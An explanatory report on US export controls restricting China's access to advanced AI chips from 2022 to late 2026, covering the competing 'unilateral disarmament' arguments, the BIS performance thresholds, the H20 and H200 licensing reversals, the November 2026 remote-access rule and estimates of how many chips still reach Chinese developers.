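# US chip export controls on China and limits on frontier AI: strategic tool or unilateral disarmament?

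## What is being restricted, and why do some call it disarmament?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. It does this through export controls, which require exporters to get a government licence before sending an item or technology abroad. President Biden's administration introduced the controls and extended them several times. President Trump's second administration has blocked some chips, released others and bargained over both. Supporters say the controls have preserved an American lead in AI. Critics say they have deprived American firms of a large market and pushed China to build a rival chip industry.

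A separate dispute concerns American AI developers themselves. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, and some members of Congress proposed a mandatory pause. Opponents answered that China would continue anyway. In both disputes, people use the language of arms control to warn of unilateral disarmament or something close to it, in which one side gives up a source of power while its rival keeps or builds its own. The policies they criticize vary widely, and some are opposites.

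### What the chips do

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and the Chinese service DeepSeek consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers through training. The model predicts the next fragment of text (a token) in an enormous collection of writing, and software measures the error and slightly adjusts every parameter to reduce it. This repeats across the whole collection.

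A common rule of thumb is that training an AI model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on ten trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can sustain perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a single chip would need more than 470 years. A cluster of ten thousand would take about 17 days. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, use even larger clusters. The industry calls this computing power "compute".

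Running a finished model, called inference, takes only about two operations per parameter for each token. But the total adds up when a popular service answers millions of requests a day, and newer models write long chains of reasoning before they reply or work through tasks on their own as agents. Inference also needs fast memory, because the processor has to fetch parameters as it generates text and does no useful arithmetic while it waits for data. Chip designers therefore surround the processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that deliver data fast enough to keep it working.

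The difference between training and inference matters for policy. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers to stay under the American performance limits. Paul Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* recounts that officials later concluded the chip suited inference very well, and blocked it in April 2025. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay hostile to the controls, says their supporters see the H20 as the last hardware chokepoint, because AI cannot move from chatbots to reasoning systems and agents without chips to run them.

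### Why so few firms can supply them

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips but owns no chip factories, so TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures its chips. The Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the HBM. To print the finest circuits on silicon, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply many of the other tools, which deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip.

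A government with leverage over a dozen companies in a few friendly countries can thus limit what reaches an entire economy. It cannot limit the ideas behind AI in the same way. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that AI knowledge leaks through published papers, public access to models and the hiring of researchers. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It disclosed little about its methods, but DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. In extreme ultraviolet lithography, by contrast, leads have lasted for decades because they depend on capital, industrial capacity and manufacturing know-how that nobody has fully written down. Arbel and Tokson use this contrast to argue that no country can win an AI race outright, but it also explains why Washington chose to control hardware.

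### Licences, and who grants them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. To export a controlled item, a company applies to BIS and states what the item is, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS consults other departments, then approves the sale, approves it with conditions or refuses it. Some rules carry a presumption of denial, which means an applicant should expect a refusal. The United States also asserts authority over certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, so its rules can cover chips made in Taiwan.

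Licensing lets an administration change course quickly. Washington stopped H20 exports to China in April 2025. According to Triolo, it did so by notifying Nvidia, AMD and Intel by letter that chips it had previously allowed now needed licences. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge on unsold stock, Fortune (2025) reported. Four months later Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would receive licences in return for 15% of their Chinese sales of the chips concerned.

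### What the controls are for

Officials have given more than one answer, and each calls for its own measure of success.

The narrowest aim of the controls is to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons, surveillance and cyber operations. American officials point to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy that the armed forces should draw on civilian technology. There is some direct evidence of military demand. The Free Press (2025) cited procurement records, reviewed by Business Insider, of attempts by the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to buy Nvidia chips for weapons systems that included robotic dogs. It also cited the case of Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, which pleaded guilty to export violations after its technology reached a sanctioned Chinese entity and was used to run simulations of hypersonic missiles. Triolo, who opposes the breadth of the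 controls, answers that no military has been shown to possess a generative AI model that gives it a decisive new capability, and that Chinese companies use AI overwhelmingly for civilian purposes. Both accounts may be accurate, since an army can want chips without yet having gained much from them. But a military programme may need far fewer chips than a frontier developer, so controls that left China's AI companies badly short of chips could still fail to stop the PLA.

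A broader aim is to keep a lead. In a speech in September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, abandoned the older "sliding scale" policy of staying a couple of generations ahead and letting the limits rise as technology improved. He wanted as large a lead as possible in certain key technologies. Some advocates go further and expect the first country to build superintelligent AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage over all others, so they think even a short lead could matter enormously. But Triolo cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, as saying that export controls were not designed to maintain American technological dominance. If the aim is to keep a lead, the relevant measures are the gap in compute between the two countries and the capability lag, which is the time Chinese models take to match American ones.

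The third aim, bargaining, arrived with the second Trump administration. The Wire China (2025) described the controls as having become something to trade in negotiations, and quoted Sullivan's objection that they "should not be up for negotiation". Asia Times reported an apparent exchange in which Nvidia could resume sales and China released exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and missile guidance. A control serves this aim if China makes a valuable concession to have it removed. This conflicts with the aim of keeping the largest possible lead, because chips sold in return for minerals, or for a share of the revenue, can then be used to train Chinese models.

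Trump's officials have added a commercial argument for selling chips to China. As summarised by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, the argument is that under a fixed performance limit, Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would win the country's large market as soon as it could match that limit. By this reasoning, the limit should rise as Chinese chips improve, which would in effect restore the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected.

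### Disarmament by regulation

The exact phrase "unilateral disarmament" appears in the debate over limits on American developers. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, published in summer 2026, attacks Senator Bernie Sanders's demand that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause AI development. It also attacks a bill he promotes with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States. "Unilateral disarmament does not work," it concludes, "especially for a country already under attack."

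The attack in question is digital. The article says Chinese hackers have already used openly available AI to break into Taiwanese government websites, and that a country that stops developing its best models loses the means to find and fix its own weaknesses. It also argues against relying on a treaty. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took effect, and four more have acquired them since. The article credits American security guarantees more than the treaty with limiting the spread, and says Washington can offer no such guarantee against cyberattacks.

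Politicians have made the broader case in different terms. Vice President JD Vance, whom Arbel and Tokson quote, feared that after an American pause "we could find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported a similar warning from David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead, which he put at only six to nine months. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) found the fear of a "unilateral slowdown" among both laboratories and policymakers.

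Vance and Sacks were talking about different policies. A pause halts some development outright, while a testing requirement may delay a release by weeks or not at all. The charge of disarmament is plausible only to the extent that a policy slows American developers while Chinese developers keep their pace. According to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, Representative Greg Casar, who wants a pause on the most advanced systems, argues that a US pause would slow China too because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025) argues against the underlying belief, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", that a country becomes safer by dismantling safety oversight to win the race.

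### Disarmament by losing a market

Opponents of the chip controls make a similar charge, but they think the United States is surrendering a commercial advantage. In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, Rakesh Kumar (2025), a professor of computer engineering at the University of Illinois, maintains that the controls on China "only pushed it to build its own AI machine". The think tank ITIF (2025) argues that a new generation of chips costs more to develop than the American market alone can pay for, and that each sale Washington forbids takes money from American research and guarantees a customer to a Chinese competitor. An opinion article in The Washington Times puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at 95% in 2022 and zero in 2025, and attributes the fall both to American controls and to China's own restrictions on foreign chips in state-funded data centres.

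These writers express the idea without using the phrase, writing instead of lost leadership and a market handed over. The military metaphor also fits less closely here, because losing a customer weakens the United States strategically only if the revenue would have paid for better chips or if Chinese dependence on American hardware gave Washington leverage. And the argument holds only if China's substitutes are good enough to take the market. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* disputes this. It compares published plans and production estimates for Huawei and Nvidia and finds Huawei falling further behind.

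### Disarmament by selling the weapons

Others direct the accusation at those who would relax the controls. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 to China, a considerably stronger chip than the H20. Rush Doshi, who had worked on China at the National Security Council, warned that the decision was "possibly decisive in the AI race", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Doshi argued that China already has the engineers and the electricity, and that American chips would supply what it lacks.

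Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, had made a similar argument against the H20 sales a few months earlier. The Washington Times (2025) introduced his warning with a line it attributes to Lenin about capitalists selling the rope that will hang them. The columnist Megan McArdle used the same image, calling the government's cut "Fifteen percent of the rope we're selling to hang ourselves". Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute quoted her approvingly.

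Some critics come close to calling H200 sales to China "unilateral disarmament", though nobody in these passages uses the phrase. The Council on Foreign Relations called the H200 decision a "unilateral concession". *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces notes with the same complaint, along with an estimate by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that the H200 was about two years ahead of anything China could make. The critics are describing a gain for China rather than disarmament in the strict sense, since the United States keeps its chips and factories. The relative effect could be the same, and it would be larger if American companies would otherwise have bought the chips sold to China.

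### Holding one charge and rejecting another

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supports both restraint at home and chip controls on China. In September 2026 he published an essay urging the industry to slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same essay he urged the American government to sell China neither advanced AI chips nor the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access (renting chips in data centres outside China). He therefore rejects the charge that restraint at home is disarmament but accepts that charge against chip sales. These positions are compatible. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes his hope of gaining "even an extra year or two" for safety research, and also his view that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.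 Someone who believes both has good reason to protect the lead with controls and then use part of it to proceed more cautiously.

Trump holds nearly the opposite position. He has rejected a slowdown because China would catch up, and his administration defends chip sales as a way to keep Huawei from taking the Chinese market. Yet its AI Action Plan of July 2025 combined deregulation at home with stronger export controls, and Sobolik accused the White House of sabotaging its own strategy when it released the H20 for sale to China less than a month later. The Cairo Review's essay condemns the controls for damaging American companies, but also calls for the two countries to stop racing and agree on safety.

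Commercial interest explains some of the pattern. The Washington Post's *Trump’s Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports* observes that limits on sales hurt American chip designers but help American cloud companies by leaving their Chinese competitors short of hardware. Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that American advocates and opponents of an AI slowdown both want to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

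The two charges about chips contradict each other when they concern the same chip, because selling the H200 cannot, on balance, both preserve American strength and arm a rival. But a person may favour selling an older chip and withholding a newer one. ITIF takes roughly this view. It supports keeping advanced chips out of Chinese military systems but says the ban on the H20 went too far. Much of the disagreement is therefore about where to set the limit.

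The debate is also about how far China can get without American hardware, and the answer affects all three charges. If Huawei is falling behind, each Nvidia chip is worth more to a Chinese developer, the case against selling is stronger, and the United States can slow down with less risk. If Kumar is right that China does not need Nvidia, selling gives China little advantage, the controls have mainly made American firms lose customers, and an American pause is much riskier.

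## How do the controls work, and how have they changed?

American officials have changed the limit on chip exports almost every year since 2022. Until early 2025, most changes closed a gap that companies had found in the previous rule. Since then, the government has also sometimes loosened the rules to sell chips or settle a trade dispute. In November 2026, it turned to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

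### October 2022: speed and interconnect

BIS released the first rules on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* outlines. A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached the thresholds for both arithmetic speed and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS set the interconnect threshold at 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect speed matters because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results.

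Nvidia's A100 met both tests. To keep its Chinese customers, Nvidia made the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800, a similarly modified version of the newer H100. Nvidia could legally sell both in China for about a year.

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a think-tank review of the Biden controls, finds two mistakes in this design. BIS underestimated how far a developer could get by combining many weaker chips, which is inefficient but works. It also relied too heavily on interconnect speed, which a manufacturer could understate or leave adjustable after the sale.

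The equipment rules set their threshold in nanometres, a label for generations of chipmaking technology in which a smaller number means finer circuits. American suppliers now needed a licence to send tools to Chinese factories making processors at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, and American citizens needed one to support that work. In September 2023 Huawei nonetheless released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. CSIS calls this the most dramatic demonstration that Washington had underestimated China's ability to work around technical limits.

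### October 2023: how BIS scores a chip

BIS rewrote the chip rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and the equipment rule in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It dropped the interconnect test, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. Arithmetic speed remained, under the name total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

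Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. A chip can usually perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same score for both. According to an analysis in the National Law Review (2026), the legal definition is twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, times the bit length. Chipmakers already count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so their advertised speeds don't need to be doubled again. Nvidia also claims double the speed for data containing many zeros, but the rule ignores that increase.

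BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could have split a powerful processor into several small ones, each under the limit, and the customer could have reconnected them. The table applies both measures to Nvidia's published figures for the A100 and H100 and to commonly reported figures for the H20.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density |
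|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |

The strictest controls applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes a "grey zone" below these thresholds, where exporters had to notify BIS and might then need a licence. This zone covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

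The H20 falls just short of both thresholds, with a TPP 32 points under 2,400 and a density under 3.2, so Nvidia could at first sell it in China without a licence. The chip also has high memory bandwidth, which TPP doesn't measure. By the reported specifications, it reads about 4 terabytes per second from its memory, against 3.35 for the H100. It can therefore fetch a model's parameters faster than the H100 despite having 15% of its TPP, which explains the H20's strength in inference.

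The 2023 rules also covered Chinese buyers outside China. Exporters now needed licences to send advanced chips to 43 countries, by Mondaq's count, because BIS suspected resale. They also needed licences to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever it took delivery. BIS also restricted more tools for making chips below the 16-nanometre line, apparently to match new Dutch and Japanese restrictions.

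### December 2024: memory and foreign-made tools

A Chinese company could still design its own AI processor and pair it with imported high-bandwidth memory. In December 2024, BIS extended export controls to that memory. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the new rules as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

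As part of the package, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added two foreign direct product rules, which give Washington authority over foreign-made goods. One covered specified chipmaking machines bound for China. The other covered a wider set of items bound for certain Chinese factories that BIS had named. A toolmaker could no longer avoid the controls simply by building the same machine in Southeast Asia.

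CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* reports that BIS also added 140 organisations to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply with specified goods. Countries such as Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions if they adopted similar controls. The exemptions left Washington dependent on those governments, since ASML and the main Japanese toolmakers would follow Dutch and Japanese law.

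### January 2025: the rest of the world

By the end of Biden's term, the obvious remaining gap in the controls was Southeast Asia. As BIS tightened the rules on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had risen into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review analysis. Data centres there could rent the chips to Chinese customers, and some of the hardware probably went on to China.

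A week before leaving office, the administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies could receive unlimited quantities. China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 H100s, and could get up to twice that by making security commitments to Washington.

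Under an exception for smaller orders, a single customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Large cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build data centres abroad if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. The rule also controlled exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models, to stop anyone from avoiding the chip limits by moving a finished model.

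Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, Trump's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It left the older controls on China in place and issued guidance. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American rules, because Huawei might have obtained them unlawfully. It also told companies that supplying chips to a data centre that trains AI models for Chinese firms was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. BIS did not formally withdraw the rule for another eighteen months.

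Chinese designers could order advanced chips from foreign factories through companies that concealed the real customer, and in 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor inside a Huawei AI chip. BIS responded with another January 2025 rule, which remains in force. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) requires contract factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. A later BIS notice (2026) lists three ways to do so, which involve a designer BIS has approved, a packaging company it has approved, or a designer that counts as authorised because it meets set criteria.

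### 2025 and 2026: licences for sale

In April 2025, a licence requirement stopped H20 sales. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, which TPP does not measure. The US government had closed this gap in the formula by letter, without changing the published thresholds. In August, a revenue-sharing deal allowed H20 sales again.

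Trade talks with China also led Washington to suspend a broader rule. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, which had been able to trade through unlisted subsidiaries. It suspended this "Affiliates Rule" in November, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) explains. The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026.

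The H200, which Trump approved for sale in December 2025 in return for 25% of the revenue, was a much larger concession than the H20. Its TPP is the same as the H100's, more than three times the 2023 limit and nearly seven times that of the H20, and its memory is larger and faster than the H100's. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented the decision by replacing the presumption of denial for China with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not qualify.

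Under the Federal Register text, applicants must meet several conditions. The sale must not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped for use in the United States, so a chip designed solely for China would have no allowance.

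The US government collects its 25% through an import tariff. The Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, so a direct charge on sales to China would have been open to legal challenge. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and BIS requires an independent test of every shipment in the United States before it continues to China. The tariff is due when the chips arrive for testing.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that the H200 policy is ambiguous, hard to enforce, and gives China more high-end chips for building frontier models. The policy's conditions address the fear that China would take chips from American buyers. They do much less to keep the chips from helping China build frontier models, because a chip that passes every test is just as useful to a Chinese developer.

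### November 2026: renting

BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule on remote access on 15 November 2026. Because it is an interim final rule, it took effect before the comment period ended, four days after the announcement, and BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027. BIS presents the rule as a way to stop companies using data centres in third countries to evade the limits on physical shipments. The rule uses the administration's current term, "super intelligence" chips, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

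According to the announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the wording as evidence of a split within the government over whether to act. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* links the timing to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's resignation a week earlier, which had increased concern about Nvidia chips for rent in Southeast Asia.

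The central provision controls how data centres worldwide use advanced chips. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese, even if it operates from Singapore. BIS will review applications case by case.

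The threshold of 12,000,000 is equivalent to just under 758 H100s, at 15,832 each. The National Law Review analysis equates this to 95 standard servers of eight H100s each, or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, at less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer import each year without a licence. The training run in the earlier example, which would take ten thousand H100s 17 days, would take 758 of them seven and a half months. A Chinese company below the threshold can therefore still do research, train smaller models and run a modest service, but it cannot realistically train a frontier model.

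Splitting the work among several sites does not necessarily avoid the limit, because the rule adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. A company might still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected centres, but this would suit inference, which divides easily into separate requests, much better than training.

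Enforcement depends on what sellers find out about their customers' customers. "Knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid liability by not asking. The seller must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, which must cover indirect Chinese ownership. If the data centre refuses or cannot supply the information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that the control also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it.

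Licence requirements can apply even after chips are delivered. If a data centre in Malaysia imports chips for local customers and later rents more than the permitted amount of computing power to a Chinese company, the operator needs an American licence. Suppliers must warn recipients about this requirement even when the original shipment needs no licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain licences if they want to continue.

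The rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops and social networks, but not any system that generates text, images or software. The exporter must still report the exempt arrangement to BIS. The rule also does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. The National Law Review analysis concludes that the text does not cover computing power a Chinese company rents from them.

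### Five countries and the foundries

A second provision deals with chips that might be physically moved out of the country they were exported to. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion in these countries, meaning the illegal movement of controlled chips to an unlicensed buyer or country. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. BIS will consider how well each government runs its export controls and cooperates on enforcement, and it threatens import restrictions and further licence requirements against governments that tolerate evasion.

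Recipients headquartered in the United States do not need these country licences, provided their suppliers file monthly reports on the products, quantities and parties involved. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for approval. But WilmerHale notes that the worldwide rental control has no exception for data centres run by American companies, so the American company would still need a licence to rent more than the threshold to Chinese companies.

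The third provision tightens the foundry rule of January 2025. BIS has removed two of the ways factories and packagers could show that a chip was not restricted, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). The change applies when the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, another country of concern or one of the five newly controlled countries. Such designers must now generally have approved or authorised status. If the designer has neither, factories also need a licence to ship covered advanced chips to any destination, which should make it harder for a Chinese designer to order chips through a front company in Singapore.

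The same document formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country allocations and control on model parameters. The new approach singles out a few risky places, and Chinese customers everywhere, but sets no quota for most of the world.

### Did BIS have the power, and was renting already illegal?

Export law covers goods, software and technology, and renting out a computer is arguably none of these. BIS once advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider sends nothing controlled to the user. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* dates this position to nearly twenty years ago. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently believing it needed the legislation. The firm doubts whether existing law supports every part of the new rule.

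BIS can answer that the licence requirement attaches to the chip, which is plainly subject to export law, and depends on what its holder does with it. BIS has long restricted goods according to their end use, and its regulations define a "transfer (in-country)" as a change in the end use or end user of an item within a foreign country. On that reading, a data centre that starts serving a large Chinese customer has changed the end use of its chips. The argument is strongest when a seller knows the purpose before shipping, and weaker against a foreign operator that bought its chips lawfully years ago and has only taken on a new client.

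Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. In the rule, BIS also says that this wording already covered data centres in which a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning that it used more than half of the computing power. BIS says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves. A Chinese firm renting 4,000 H100s in a centre of 10,000 would not meet the older test but would be well above the new threshold.

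Morrison Foerster calls the claims about earlier deployments significant but contestable. The National Law Review analysis mocks them as retroactive, because the 2023 text did not expressly mention computing as a service. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the 2023 license requirement applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. But a rule on sending chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary does not settle whether the same requirement covers renting chips to it.

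In May 2025, BIS described training models for Chinese companies in foreign data centres as a warning sign of possible military use. This makes it harder to accept BIS's position that such training was already unlawful whenever a Chinese company was the main user, since "warning sign" is an odd description of a violation. The companies therefore have a good case that they lacked fair notice before November 2026. That argument will be hard to make about their conduct from now on, though they may still dispute BIS's authority.

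### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument about authority. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. That power could extend to chips in American data centres, which the November rule leaves out. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, and the Senate version's sponsors include the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Ron Wyden. WilmerHale reported on 18 November that the bill had not become law.

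Cotton also introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. To counter smuggling, it would require exported AI chips to carry a mechanism for verifying their location, so that an exporter could detect a chip that had left its approved destination. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

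## How much American computing power still reaches China?

American AI chips reach Chinese developers in three ways. Nvidia has sold some under licence, smugglers have brought others into the country, and Chinese companies rent more in data centres abroad. Nobody has published a reliable total. Figures for each route suggest that it has probably supplied tens of thousands of advanced chips or more, but these figures vary greatly in reliability. Nvidia reports its licensed sales to investors, while smuggling estimates have very wide margins of error and most evidence about renting comes from press reports on single projects.

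### Licensed sales

Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from H20 chips in China in 2024, according to *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the Brookings think tank. Sales never recovered from the 2025 ban, even after Washington lifted it. H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, so Brookings slightly overstates the drop when it writes that Nvidia sold none after the reversal. At the Chinese price of about $172,000 for a module of eight, $50 million would buy some 2,300 chips.

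This time the obstacle was Beijing, which told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. In September 2025 it went further and ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*.

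The much stronger H200 met the same resistance. After Trump approved it in December 2025, Nvidia told Chinese customers that it hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Chinese companies had ordered more than two million, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters figures cited by the Russian site ServerNews in *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. Washington cleared ten Chinese buyers, but Brookings found that Nvidia had not sold them any H200s by mid-May 2026.

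Some chips got through after that. Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could seek permission to buy limited quantities for training, with a likely total below 200,000. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. That would be about 89,000 chips at ServerNews's price of roughly $27,000 per H200. The true number could be higher or lower, because the sales figure covers every licensed Hopper data-centre product and large buyers negotiate their own prices.

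The sales were unexpected, because Nvidia had told investors in August to assume no revenue from data-centre processors in China that quarter. They made up only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the period. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

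A Reuters report from the same month, published by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, is hard to reconcile with these accounts. It cites two unnamed people who say about 600,000 H200s are sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing has not approved large imports. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia says it sold to China in the quarter. If Chinese customers had already bought them all, Nvidia should have reported far higher revenue.

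One possible explanation is that Nvidia or its distributors still own most of the stock. ServerNews put Nvidia's inventory in December 2025 at 700,000, including 100,000 combined processors called GH200s, which left about 600,000 ordinary H200s unsold. But the matching numbers may be a coincidence. CNA does not say who owns the chips in Hong Kong, and Nvidia did not comment, so the $2.4 billion figure is more reliable.

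In any case, Chinese developers get no computing power from chips stored in a Hong Kong warehouse. CNA also reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months, which is broadly consistent with a total of 89,000. Ten thousand is enough for the 17-day training run in the earlier example, so even this restricted trade gave several companies enough chips for serious training.

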